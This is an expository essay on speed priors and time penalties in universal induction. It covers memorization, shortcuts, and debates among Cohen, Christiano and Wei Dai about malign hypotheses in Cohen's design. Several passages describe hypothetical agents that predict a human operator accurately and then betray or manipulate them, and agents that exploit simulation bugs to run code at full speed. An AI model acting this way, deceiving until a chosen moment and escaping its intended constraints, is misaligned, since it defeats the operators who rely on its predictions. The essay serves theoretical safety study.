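Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough time penalty produces a lookup table that memorizes everything. This is true of hard time limits that exclude the rule and of moderate per-step penalties on total time. It is true of a logarithmic penalty only in principle, because the settings Levin and Schmidhuber used are far from the break-even point. The claim also covers priors on circuits, where its truth depends on whether the prior penalizes size or depth.

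A table can also receive a much smaller penalty than its size suggests. Christiano gave an example in the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an early version of Cohen's design. The prior in that version depended on the length of the shortest program that could write out a hypothesis, and it did not penalize the time this program took. Christiano supposed that an accurate hypothesis needs at least 10^15 steps to simulate the physics of one episode (one session with the human operator). With β below 0.999, the penalty for those steps is more than 1.4 trillion bits.

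A program could instead run the simulation in advance, without penalty, and write the predictions for the first N episodes into a table. The program only has to specify N, which takes very few bits even for some enormous numbers. The prior would favor the table until the number of episodes exceeded the largest number that a program of about a trillion bits could print.

Cohen accepted the point and suggested penalizing the preparation as well, at perhaps a twentieth of the normal rate. Preparing 20 episodes would then add as much penalty as the table removes, so precomputation would reduce the total penalty only for fewer than 20 episodes. Cohen and colleagues later replaced the prior altogether.

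### Rules that Levin search found from three examples

In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber searched for short, fast programs that write the weights of a neural network. The search used a logarithmic time penalty and found rules that generalized.

In one task, the network had 100 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its output was the sum of the weights on the inputs that were 1. It had to learn from three examples to count the 1s in its input. Infinitely many sets of weights fit three examples, but the network counts correctly on every input only if all 100 weights equal 1.

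Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, reproduced the experiment with the original 13 kinds of instruction. Their search ran 74 programs and found two that fit the examples, both of which generalized to all the other inputs. Each program is only four numbers long, two for an instruction that outputs a weight of 1 and two for a jump back to the start, but takes 201 steps to write the weights.

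In a second task, the network had to add up the positions of the 1s, so each weight had to equal its own position. On its 16,733rd try, the search found an eight-number program that took 303 steps and also generalized. After Piepenbrock and Brugman changed two of the available instructions, the shortest solutions had nine numbers and the search tried 69,349 programs before finding the first.

These experiments are direct evidence about speed priors because GUESS, the procedure that defines S_Fast, is very similar to Schmidhuber's search. But the evidence is limited because the problems were tiny and each had a very short solution in the chosen language. According to the 1997 paper, large-scale use would need much more work.

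Another version of the counting task, cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, makes the trade-off between length and time easy to calculate. It searches for a program that counts the 1s directly, in a language with eight instructions of 3 bits each. The search tried 770,603 programs in about a second and found a five-instruction, 15-bit loop that reads a bit, adds it to a running total and repeats. The loop takes 402 steps on a 100-bit input and gave the right count on all 200 test inputs.

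The three training answers were 25, 50 and 75. Storing them at 7 bits each would take 21 bits, which is more than the whole loop, even without the code to choose between them. But the loop is short partly because the language has an instruction for repeating as long as there is input left.

### Why shortcuts are the nearer danger

All 200 test inputs were 100 bits long, like the training inputs, so the test could not have exposed a program that works only at that length. One such program sets the total to zero and then, instead of a loop, has 100 copies of the instructions for reading a bit and adding it to the total. On a 120-bit input, it would ignore the last 20 bits.

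When the penalty on computation time is too strong, the prior can favor a program that writes out each repetition of a loop instead of using the loop. Programmers call this unrolling a loop, and Hubinger names it as a typical failure of speed priors. The unrolled program fails on any input that needs more repetitions than the training data did.

The unrolled program is 603 bits long, 588 more than the loop, and takes 201 steps, half as many. Halving the time reduces a logarithmic penalty by λ, so the prior favors the unrolled program only if λ is above 588. With a penalty of c per step of total time, the result depends on the number of inputs. With three inputs, the unrolled program saves 603 steps, and the prior favors it if c is above 0.98. With 1,000 inputs, it saves 201,000 steps, and the prior favors it if c is above 0.0029.

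A lookup table has to grow as new data arrive, but a shortcut stays the same length while the total time it saves increases. More training data of the same kind can therefore make a shortcut more attractive under a per-step penalty.

Hubinger's other example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing around in a fixed cube. A simple general rule checks every pair of spheres for a collision. If the spheres collide only with close neighbors during training, a program can check only those pairs and still predict everything correctly. Once the spheres mix, this program misses collisions between spheres that started far apart and shows them passing through each other.

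Suppose there are 1,000 spheres, numbered by their starting places in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. The general rule checks all 499,500 pairs at each moment, while the shortcut checks only the 2,700 pairs that started side by side. If each check takes one step, the shortcut is 185 times as fast, or 7.5 doublings. The shortcut could also be short, because the numbering makes neighbors easy to specify. Suppose specifying them takes 40 extra bits.

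The table shows the penalty at which each fast hypothesis overtakes the rule it replaces. The last column assumes a per-step penalty on total time, with 1,000 inputs for the unrolled loop and 1,000 moments for the spheres.

| Fast hypothesis | Extra length | Wins if λ is above | Wins if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored multiplication answers | 990,000 bits | 286,000 | 0.067 |
| Unrolled loop | 588 bits | 588 | 0.0029 |
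| Checking only neighboring spheres | 40 bits | 5.3 | 0.00000008 |

The lengths and step counts for the multiplication and sphere examples are invented, but the ordering doesn't depend much on them. At λ = 1 the general rule wins all three comparisons, though the sphere shortcut would win if it needed fewer than 7.5 extra bits, and some shortcuts might be no longer than the rule they replace. At λ = 10, which still left a useful error bound for a million symbols, the sphere shortcut wins as described.

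Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, provide some experimental evidence. They have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can perform in sequence. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained shallow transformers to track the state of a simple machine as it reads a series of inputs, such as whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s.

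"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate a finite-state machine on T inputs with depth proportional to log T, and that for many machines the depth doesn't need to grow with T. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training found such shallow solutions for a wide variety of machines, but the trained networks did poorly on longer sequences and on data unlike their training data.

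Memorization would also have satisfied the depth limit, but a network would need to store an answer for every possible sequence, or 2^100 answers for 100 binary inputs. Liu and colleagues could guide transformers to a step-by-step solution by training them to write out intermediate states.

### How far diverse data can help

Hubinger replies to these examples in the essay that the shortcut would make visible errors if the training data contained plenty of collisions between spheres that started far apart. A reasonable mixture of penalties on length and time might then favor the full rule. Hubinger adds that it is unfair to compare a speed prior with a perfect simplicity prior, which nobody can compute.

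Whether this reply works depends on the form of the penalty. A program could keep the shortcut and store each distant collision as an exception. Each exception might take 30 bits, 10 for each of the two spheres and 10 for the time. At λ = 10 the shortcut starts 35 bits ahead of the general rule, so two exceptions are enough to put the general rule ahead. Diverse data therefore easily fix this failure under a logarithmic penalty.

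With a per-step penalty on total time, the shortcut's lead keeps growing. At c = 10^−6, it gains about half a bit per moment, so the general rule wins in the long run only if distant collisions happen more often than about once every 60 moments. At c = 10^−4, they would have to happen at least 1.7 times per moment. Below these rates, the learner keeps adding exceptions and never adopts the general rule, however long training lasts.

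A better hypothesis than either of these is a program that sorts the spheres by their current positions and checks only those that are close together now. If this needs 15,000 more steps per moment than the shortcut, then at c = 10^−6 it beats the shortcut in the long run when distant collisions happen more than once in 2,000 moments. It is also much faster than checking every pair, so the time penalty would improve the learner's choice of general rule.

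Adding longer inputs is less effective against unrolled loops, because a program can repeat the same instructions more times to cover them. For inputs of n bits, unrolling the counting loop adds about 6n bits of length and saves about 2n steps on each input. The prior therefore favors the unrolled program when the per-step penalty c is above roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, whatever their length. Under a logarithmic penalty, longer inputs help, because the extra length grows with n while the saving stays fixed at one halving of the running time.

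Experiments and proofs about transformers partly support the reply, although these networks had no explicit time penalty. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), two lengths are equal in every training sequence, so a shortcut based on position gets every training answer right but fails when the lengths differ. The paper proves that training avoids this shortcut when the data are diverse enough, and that the data must be more diverse when there are more possible trigger symbols.

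*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also reports that transformers need the right data to learn how to tell which points in a network are connected.

The number of different training tasks also affects whether a model memorizes. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, a 2026 paper, compares training on 10 tasks with training on 100. With 10 tasks, error on the training data kept falling while error on the test data rose, a sign of memorization. With 100 tasks, both errors fell throughout. When the inputs were larger, the model needed a greater variety of tasks to generalize equally well.

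This benefit may not last. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that a model trained on a fixed number of tasks can learn a general method and then, if training continues for long enough, move back toward memorized tasks. Task variety that is sufficient early in training may therefore be too little later.

### When random guessing wins

In the discussion of Cohen's design, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, considered the most extreme setting, where β is so small that the penalty for almost any computation outweighs its benefit. The hypothesis with the most weight would then copy random bits directly to its output and predict nothing. Cohen agreed that such a hypothesis would stay on top for a long time, but replied that it is "not dangerous".

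Random guessing gives each bit of data a probability of 1/2, so it loses one bit of weight per bit of data relative to a hypothesis that predicts perfectly. On Christiano's figures, the time penalty on an accurate hypothesis is at least 1.4 trillion bits. Random guessing would therefore outweigh that hypothesis for the first 1.4 trillion bits of data, or about 180 gigabytes. Cohen's design acts only on the hypothesis with the most weight, so the design would have no useful predictions until another hypothesis overtook random guessing.

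Wei Dai later noticed that the delay is finite for any positive β, because the design penalizes computation per episode. With a penalty of c per step of total time, the delay can last forever, because a hypothesis that spends more than 1/c extra steps on each bit loses more weight to the penalty than it could gain by predicting that bit perfectly.

Random guessing can also beat lookup tables. Storing an unpredictable bit makes a program one bit longer, and guessing it lowers the program's weight by one bit, so a table whose entries each come up only once does no better than guessing. In the multiplication example, an entry takes 34 bits and saves 17 bits of guessing each time its problem appears, so it is worth storing only if the problem appears at least three times. The earlier break-even conditions left out guessing because they required both hypotheses to reproduce the data exactly.

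A user could easily tell that a learner had learned nothing if it gave every outcome the same probability. Reliance on shortcuts is harder to notice, because the learner's predictions are confident and correct until conditions change.

For some data, random guessing is close to the best that any fast predictor can do. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a secret random seed into a long string. No fast test can distinguish this string from a random one. They look for the model that minimizes its own length plus the expected number of bits it needs to encode the string. They prove that if the model has to run in polynomial time, it needs almost n bits on average to encode a string of n bits, nearly as many as for pure noise.

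A speed prior that penalizes each program separately would behave differently from a time limit on the whole learner. If the seed has 128 bits, some short, fast program contains the right seed. At λ = 1, that program would overtake random guessing once the string was somewhat longer than the program's length plus its time penalty. But the learner might have to try 2^128 seeds to find the program, so a limit on its total time would leave it guessing at random.

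## What goes wrong when the penalty is too weak

A short program that simulates a universe full of agents keeps most of its prior weight under a weak time penalty. A logarithmic penalty can be too weak even when it looks severe, because it turns enormous running times into small numbers of bits.

### What a simulated universe costs

Suppose a program needs 10^120 steps to simulate a universe until its inhabitants start making predictions. At λ = 1, the rate in Levin's Kt, the penalty is log2(10^120), or about 399 bits (50 bytes), roughly the length of one short line of text.

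| Steps | Penalty at λ = 1/2 | Penalty at λ = 1 | Penalty at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 25 bits | 50 bits | 498 bits |
| 10^120 | 199 bits | 399 bits | 3,986 bits |
| 10^1000 | 1,661 bits | 3,322 bits | 33,219 bits |

A detailed theory of people could take up far more bits than any of these penalties. Suppose it fills a megabyte, which is 8 million bits. At λ = 1, a program that didn't need to store the theory could run 2^8,000,000 times as long as one that did and still have the same prior probability.

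A penalty of c = 10^−18 bits per step would add up to 10^102 bits for a program that runs for 10^120 steps, which is more than the program could make up for by being shorter.

With a logarithmic penalty, even the 399 bits may not count against the malign hypothesis, because a benign program that simulates our universe from its beginning and reads off one person's typing might need about as many steps. The two penalties would then be nearly equal, and the comparison would depend only on the differences in the programs' length and running time.

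Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes Wei Dai's example of how small the difference in computation time could be. Two universes have the same physics but different starting conditions. A civilization in one colonizes its universe and builds a trillion physical reconstructions of a planet in the other, with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. Each reconstruction takes about as many bits to specify as the real planet, so together they outweigh it by a trillion to one, or 40 bits.

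Dai was discussing the Solomonoff prior, but a logarithmic penalty would not change much. Suppose both programs simulate the same volume of space, and the colonized universe has to run twice as long. The reconstructions then get an extra penalty of only λ bits, so λ would have to exceed 40 to cancel their advantage.

Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing that, even without a time penalty, the program has to specify when to start reading, which may take many bits if the simulations happen very late. Picking out an arbitrary moment among 10^120 takes about 399 bits, the same as Levin's penalty. The agents could avoid most of these bits by acting at moments that are simple to describe, such as after a round number of steps.

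Quantum mechanics further increases the time penalty on the benign simulation. The known general methods for simulating quantum particles exactly on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. If n particles take 2^n steps, the penalty at λ = 1 is n bits, which would be more than 10^27 bits for a room of air and furniture. In a universe like the Game of Life, by contrast, an ordinary computer can update each cell in a few steps. The time penalty could therefore rule out an exact simulation of our physics but barely affect the agents' universe.

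### The minimum penalty

Suppose a benign theory and a malign hypothesis have predicted the data equally well so far. Their lengths are L_benign and L_malign, and their running times are t_benign and t_malign. As with a rule and a lookup table, the prior favors the benign theory only if that theory's extra length is less than the time penalty it avoids.

If the malign hypothesis is slower, the benign theory has more weight when

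λ > (L_benign − L_malign) / (log2 t_malign − log2 t_benign)

If the malign hypothesis is both shorter and faster than the benign theory, it has more weight at every value of λ, and raising λ increases its advantage. If it is both longer and slower, the benign theory has more weight even at λ = 0.

The table uses invented lengths. In the first two rows, the malign hypothesis takes 2^399 steps, about 10^120, and the benign theory takes 2^60.

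| Extra length of the benign theory | Extra running time of the malign hypothesis | Minimum λ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 339 doublings | 0.59 |
| 999,000 bits | 339 doublings | 2,947 |
| 200 bits | 1 doubling | 200 |

The second row compares a million-bit theory with a 1,000-bit universe. At λ = 2,947, the prior would already favor the shortcut for colliding spheres, which needed only λ = 5.3, and the unrolled loop, which needed 588. A weaker penalty than Levin's is enough for the first row. The penalty required therefore depends mostly on the difference in length between the two hypotheses, and Cohen and Christiano could not agree on which is shorter.

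If the benign theory is barely ahead, a malign hypothesis still gets almost half the weight in the next prediction. Reducing the malign share to one in a million requires a lead of about 20 bits. In the first row, this raises the minimum λ only from 0.59 to 0.65, because each unit of λ adds 339 bits to that lead. In the third row, it raises the minimum from 200 to 220.

If the penalty is on total time, the minimum λ also rises slowly with the amount of data, because a long start counts for less as both hypotheses keep predicting. Suppose the benign theory takes 2^40 steps per symbol, so that its 2^60 steps cover about a million symbols. After 2^50 symbols (about a quadrillion), it has taken 2^90 steps. The difference between the two hypotheses' total times has then shrunk from 339 doublings to 309, and the minimum λ in the second row has risen from 2,947 to 3,233.

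### The argument over methods A and B

In 2019, Dai, Cohen and Christiano argued about these differences in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which presented Cohen's design with a per-step penalty. Dai began with quantum mechanics, pointing out that an exact simulation of the real world would take exponential time, so its prior weight might be too small for any realistic amount of data to overcome. Cohen agreed that this was a practical problem and suggested weakening the penalty by raising β. Dai then worried that the leading hypothesis would be an alien superintelligence instead of a simulation of physics. The superintelligence would run efficiently on an ordinary computer and predict the human operator well until it chose an output that manipulated the operator.

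Cohen replied by comparing two programs. Method A is whatever algorithm the aliens would use to predict the operator. Method B simulates aliens who decide to use method A, runs method A, and also works out when to betray the user. The extra work makes method B slower, so it has less weight.

Dai answered that method B could still be shorter. Writing out an algorithm that predicts a human accurately on an ordinary computer might take more bits than specifying an alien superintelligence with a reason to invent that algorithm. And if β is close enough to 1 for exact physics to be a viable hypothesis, the extra time adds little to the penalty.

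Suppose exact quantum physics takes 2^300 steps per session, and the learner will see a trillion bits of data. Exact physics can overtake random guessing only if its total penalty is below a trillion bits, so c, the penalty per step, has to be below 5 × 10^−79 bits. If method B takes 2^60 more steps than method A, its extra penalty is then less than 10^−60 bits. A penalty weak enough to admit exact physics therefore has almost no effect on the relative weight of the two methods, and the one with the shorter program gets more weight.

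Cohen doubted that method B would be shorter. Cohen expected an efficient approximation of quantum dynamics, if one exists, to have a "concise and lovely mathematical description". Stating it directly would take fewer bits than describing a Game of Life universe in which some life form discovers it.

Dai did not expect quantum dynamics to have such an approximation in general, and thought it more likely that a superintelligence could find many separate tricks for speeding up a simulation of a human mind. Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general AI that has some reason to go there. A program that listed the solution to every problem along the way could be much longer.

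Cohen then described how the aliens could draw possible worlds at random from a prior, after adjusting it for the fact that someone in a simple universe is doing the drawing. The adjusted prior would be better than the original, but Cohen thought that writing it down directly would take fewer bits than describing a universe whose inhabitants happen to choose it.

Dai objected that aliens who wanted influence would look for worlds that they could take over and that were worth taking over, rather than draw worlds at random. To predict a world richer than their own, they might have to do the equivalent of our physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Cohen conceded that Dai might be "more or less right". With those considerations included, the aliens' way of choosing worlds might take longer to describe than a program that also turns malign. That left slowness as Cohen's main defense.

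### Deriving an approximation instead of storing it

Christiano put Dai's point in general terms. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A hypothesis that directly states the approximation needs all N bits. An agent that starts from the physics can work out the approximation, so its program leaves out most of those N bits.

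Similarly, a human scientist who knew the basic laws of particle physics could use them to design fast prediction methods full of special cases and rules of thumb. Those methods would be much longer than a program that does science, so a prior that favors short programs would give them little weight.

Suppose n is 1,000 bits, N is a million bits and the agent itself takes 10,000 bits. The agent spends 2^70 steps deriving the approximation and 2^60 steps using it, while the direct hypothesis takes only 2^60 steps. The agent's program is 989,000 bits shorter, but its running time is about 10 doublings longer. The direct hypothesis therefore has more weight only if λ is above about 98,900 bits per doubling.

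Cohen objected that this comparison was unfair, because reasoning that has seen the data will do better than a prior that hasn't. Christiano answered that the reasoning need not use the data. An agent that knows the physics can judge an approximation by how closely it matches the physics. It could work out, for instance, that treating a distant planet as a single point gives nearly the right gravity, without observing a planet.

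Christiano and Cohen agreed that the prior contains short programs that do science. Christiano thought these programs would dominate the prior and might well be malign. Cohen thought a program that only does science would take fewer bits than one that does science and then betrays the user, so the prior would give the honest program more weight.

Cohen tried to show that no agent was needed by proposing to replace a slow model of the world with the best approximation that runs in far fewer steps. The phrase "the best approximation to this model within that many steps" adds only a few bits to the slow model's description. Christiano replied that a program that searched every candidate for this approximation would have almost no weight, because the search takes so long.

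There are about 2^N programs of N bits, so trying them all takes at least 2^N steps, and the penalty at λ = 1 is at least N bits. Storing the approximation would add no more bits than that. But in the example above, a better search that found the approximation in 2^1,000 steps would be penalized by only about 1,000 bits, while storing the approximation would take a million.

Cohen then suggested using some efficient search method and stopping at the first approximation that was good enough. Christiano asked for an example of a search method that would not lose to some agent, meaning that every agent would be either slower or longer than it. Christiano argued that almost any agent could serve as the search method, with a few more bits to help it understand its situation, and that a simulated petri dish in which an agent would eventually gain influence might also work.

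Cohen had no finished example, but replied that the most useful algorithms people have found tend to have short descriptions, and that a powerful search method might have one too. A program could then contain from the start the method that an agent would discover.

Small differences in program length would decide whether the prior favors the agent or a search method without goals. If the two are equally fast, a 100-bit difference favors the shorter one by a factor of 2^100 at every λ, so no choice of λ helps if the agent is shorter. Nobody has written either program, so the argument rests on guesses about whether the shortest good problem-solver needs goals.

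When two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* resumed the dispute in 2025, the first defended a learner that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. The second objected that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, so the learner might settle on a program that is itself a general learner. The first replied that a general learner running some program P is almost never the shortest way to run P. That is true if the general learner has to store P, but one that works P out can be shorter than P. The second commenter thought that even moderately complex worlds would need longer descriptions than many general learners.

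The first commenter also relied on the limit on total prediction error. The second replied that an agent can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction, and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds rule out agents.

### How much slower the agents would be

After Cohen conceded the point about length, much of the debate in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concerned speed. Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life inside a simulated universe makes a program extremely slow. Cohen was also 97% confident that agents who run a prediction method inside their own simulated world take at least twice as long as a machine built for it.

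Such slowdowns matter little under a logarithmic penalty. At λ = 1, a program that is 11 bits shorter can be 1,000 times slower and still have more weight. A per-step penalty is harsher. At c = 10^−9, a predictor that takes 2^40 steps loses about 1,100 bits, and a version half as fast loses about 2,200.

Christiano did not accept that the agents had to be slower, because all the hypotheses run on the same underlying machine. A program could let the agents write code for that machine and then hand control to that code, which would run as fast as any other hypothesis. Christiano thought that allowing this would add very little to the program's length.

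Dai noted that not every machine allows this. The programming language C, for example, has no built-in instruction that runs a piece of text as C code at full speed. Christiano replied that a bug in the simulation could have the same effect. Some C programs keep using memory after releasing it, and an attacker can exploit this to run new code. Agents inside a simulation with such a bug might be able to do the same.

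A designer could try to choose a machine that gives programs no way to run new code at full speed. Christiano thought a machine for a speed prior should be able to run any program without much slowdown, but agreed that giving this up would be fine if it helped safety. Cohen said the design already worked this way, because each hypothesis was a separate Turing machine with fixed rules, so an agent inside one could run new code only by simulating it.

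Dai suggested that an agent's code could include the most important inner loops of the prediction method. Cohen saw this as a sliding scale. A program that contains only a simple universe is short and slow. Building in parts of the prediction method makes it faster but longer. Once the whole method is built in, the program is method A with a betrayal added, so it is longer than method A alone.

Christiano replied that building in the innermost part of a single loop would avoid nearly all the slowdown. Suppose a predictor spends 99.9% of its steps in one small loop, and the agent simulates code at a hundredth of full speed. If the agent simulates the whole predictor, the predictor runs 100 times slower, which adds 6.6λ bits to the penalty. If the loop runs at full speed and the agent simulates only the rest, the predictor runs 10% slower, which adds 0.14λ bits.

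The honest predictor needs the same loop, so the loop gives neither program an advantage in length. The agent's program is then shorter whenever the rest of the prediction method takes more bits than the agent. Cohen's sliding scale compares only the two ends, so it doesn't exclude a program in between that is both short and nearly as fast as method A.

A malign hypothesis might even run faster than a benign one by not simulating every action. Cohen's system uses each hypothesis to predict what would follow from each action the system might take. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a hypothesis that simulates only the actions a human might choose and those that serve its own goals, and immediately predicts a reward of zero for every other action. A benign hypothesis would have to simulate them all. Cohen replied that the penalty counts only the computation for actions the system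 actually takes, so skipping the others doesn't lower it. A prior that penalized the computation for every possible action would favor hypotheses that skip actions in this way.

The agents would also have to guess how strong the learner's time penalty is. Cohen thought that they would lose weight if their predictions were too slow for the penalty, or if they saved so much time that rival hypotheses were more accurate. They would do best to match the learner's own trade-off between speed and accuracy. But an agent that can predict human behavior could probably estimate one number.

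### One hypothesis or an average of many

Most of the learners discussed so far average over all hypotheses, but Cohen's system acts only on the one with the most weight. Cohen thought this made malign hypotheses much less dangerous. In an average, malign hypotheses with a combined weight of a tenth or even a fiftieth might be able to take over. If only the top hypothesis counts, a single malign hypothesis has to outweigh each of the others, because the weights of hypotheses with the same aim aren't combined.

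Suppose one benign theory has 40% of the weight and 60 malign hypotheses have 1% each. If the malign hypotheses all make the same false prediction, a learner that averages over all the hypotheses gives that prediction 60% probability, while a learner that uses only the top hypothesis follows the benign theory. If instead one malign hypothesis has 40% and 60 benign theories have 1% each, the averaging learner gives the truth 60% probability, but the learner that uses the top hypothesis follows only the malign one.

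Cohen's comparison of methods A and B also depends on this choice. If each betrayal adds 10 bits to method A, method A always has more weight than any single version with a betrayal. But there could be up to 1,024 different 10-bit additions, so the combined weight of these versions could equal method A's. A learner that averages over them would be at risk if many made the same false prediction at the same time.

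Christiano doubted that using only the top hypothesis would help much. In a universal prior, some hypothesis always happens to be slightly shorter than its rivals, so picking the top one is much like drawing one at random in proportion to weight. If malign hypotheses have most of the weight, the top one will probably be malign. He also thought that for most possible laws of physics, the simplest model of the data would contain an agent.

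This disagreement affected Cohen's estimate of the danger. For the first version of the prior, which did not penalize preparation, Cohen put the chance that agents would dominate at about one in five and considered that very high for a safety argument.

### Agents that need no universe

A penalty strong enough to exclude simulated universes may not exclude agents. Dai argued that as the penalty gets stronger, the leading hypothesis could become a program that directly contains an agent's code. Such a program is longer than one that simulates a simple universe, but it doesn't have to simulate the evolution of life.

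For example, the program for the agent in Christiano's argument, including the physics it starts from, takes 11,000 bits and runs for about 2^70 steps. The table shows program length plus time penalty for this agent and for the simulated universe and the benign theory from earlier. In each column, the program with the lowest total has the most prior weight.

| Hypothesis | Length | Steps | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | λ = 3,000 | λ = 100,000 |
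|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe with evolved agents | 1,000 bits | 2^399 | 1,399 | 40,900 | 1,198,000 | 39,901,000 |
| Directly coded agent | 11,000 bits | 2^70 | 11,070 | 18,000 | 221,000 | 7,011,000 |
| Benign theory | 1,000,000 bits | 2^60 | 1,000,060 | 1,006,000 | 1,180,000 | 7,000,000 |

The coded agent overtakes the simulated universe at about λ = 30. The benign theory overtakes the simulated universe at 2,947, but by then the coded agent is far ahead of both. The benign theory comes first only above 98,900. Someone who set λ by considering only evolved civilizations would choose a value more than 30 times too low.

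A per-step penalty has the same weakness. At c = 10^−18, it excludes the universe with evolved agents, but it penalizes the coded agent by only about 1,200 bits. That is too little to offset the coded agent's advantage, because its program is 989,000 bits shorter than the benign theory.

These figures assume that the only benign competitor is a long theory that stores everything it needs. If Cohen is right about short search methods, there could be a benign one that takes 10,900 bits and runs as fast as the coded agent. It would have more weight than all three programs at any λ between about 30 and 98,900. Above that range, the long benign theory would have the most weight, so no agent would have the most weight at any λ above about 30.

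Wyeth argues against coded agents in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. A program that can specify intelligence directly could use the same description to locate the intelligent beings in our own universe, so it would not need another universe to find them. This objection weakens the case for coded agents under the Solomonoff prior. It is less convincing under a time penalty, because the program that locates people in our universe has to simulate that universe first, while a coded agent can predict them with approximations.

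Christiano believed that the only good arguments for a time penalty apply when the penalty is so strong that a hypothesis's length hardly matters, because such a penalty could exclude all reasoning. Christiano added that the strength required depends on the physics. The more computation the world takes to predict, the stronger the penalty has to be.

Suppose an agent reasons for 2^60 steps before it starts predicting, and its program is 100 bits shorter than a benign theory's program, which predicts in the same way without the reasoning. If predicting takes P steps, the agent's extra penalty is λ × log2(1 + 2^60/P).

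| Steps spent on predictions | Extra running time of the agent | Minimum λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 10 doublings | 10 |
| 2^60 | 1 doubling | 100 |
| 2^70 | 0.0014 doublings | 71,000 |
| 2^80 | 0.0000014 doublings | 73 million |

A moderate λ is enough when predictions take little computation, because the agent's reasoning then makes up most of its running time. When predictions take a lot of computation, the reasoning is a tiny part of the total and barely increases a logarithmic penalty.

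With a penalty of c bits per step of total time, the minimum c doesn't depend on P. The agent's extra 2^60 steps add more than 100 bits to its penalty whenever c is above 8.7 × 10^−17. But the same penalty applies to the benign theory's predictions. At the minimum c, it comes to about 102,000 bits if those predictions take 2^70 steps, and about 105 million bits if they take 2^80. The theory would need at least that many bits of data to overtake random guessing.

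## What a theory of human data must store and what it must compute

These comparisons used invented figures for the length of the benign theory of people, often a million bits, and for its running time, often 2^60 steps. Predicting human text takes both storage and computation. A good theory has to store the many names, dates and prices that follow from no rule. It may also have to repeat much of the work behind arguments and plans that took people hours to develop. A strong time penalty barely affects stored facts, because looking them up is fast, but it can count too heavily against the reasoning.

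### Facts that have no rule

Suppose the data mention the dates of birth of 100,000 people, ten times each, and the dates span 200 years, or about 73,000 days. A theory that always assigns equal probability to every day loses about 16 bits of weight per mention, or about 16 million bits in total.

A table of dates of birth for 100,000 people needs about 17 bits to identify each person and 16 for the date, or 3.3 million bits in all. A program can instead omit the table, guess each date at its first mention, and look it up in the earlier data after that. The guesses add 1.6 million bits of prediction loss in total. Either way, each date adds at least 16 bits once, to the program's length or to its loss. In the multiplication example, the alternative to the lookup table was a rule that also covered new problems. Dates of birth have no such rule, so here the table is a good hypothesis.

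A malign hypothesis has to predict the same dates, so these bits add to its length too. A program that simulated our entire history could in principle compute the dates. But if chance events at the quantum level influenced who was born when, that program would have to store the outcomes of those events instead. A malign hypothesis can save length only on things it can derive, such as chemistry from the laws of physics.

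Memorization can be useful even for something a learner has seen only once. Many datasets have a "long tail" of rare cases, and Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the main obstacle to accurate prediction is often a shortage of data about these cases, rather than errors in the data. By Feldman's informal definition, a learner memorizes an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

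For instance, suppose 10,000 rare kinds of example each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming up, so together they make up a tenth of the data. A training set of 100,000 examples will contain about 3,700 of these kinds exactly once. Those kinds account for 3.7% of new examples, and a learner that ignores anything it has seen only once can do no better than guess on them.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that experiments on images and language support Feldman's theory. It adds that memorizing hurts when many labels are wrong, and that the theory's assumptions may not hold for more typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that a model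 can combine memorized rare cases to handle new ones.

### How much language models store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on data with no patterns. Each training sequence had 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 704 bits of information. The models used the GPT-2 design and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. After a million training steps, the researchers calculated how many bits each model would need to encode its training data, then subtracted that number from the data's total information to get the amount the model had stored.

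As the dataset grew, the amount the models stored rose and then leveled off. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for 32-bit ones. One 16-bit model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 of the random sequences.

These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. They also depend on the setup. An earlier study by other researchers found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained a different family of transformers on random labels in 96 runs and found that each extra parameter added about 0.78 bits of storage.

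Memorization is harder to measure in real text, since a model can predict a passage without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training question that asks for 2^100. The answer has 31 digits, which take about 103 bits to store, but a program can compute it by doubling 1 a hundred times. A model that answers correctly may have stored the answer or computed it. The researchers therefore counted information as memorized only if a larger reference model, trained on much more text, could not supply it.

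They trained models on deduplicated 64-token passages from the web. The models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, memorization fell and the models began to predict unseen text better. When the training set was very small, a model could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, the success rate on training passages fell to almost exactly the rate on unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from generalization.

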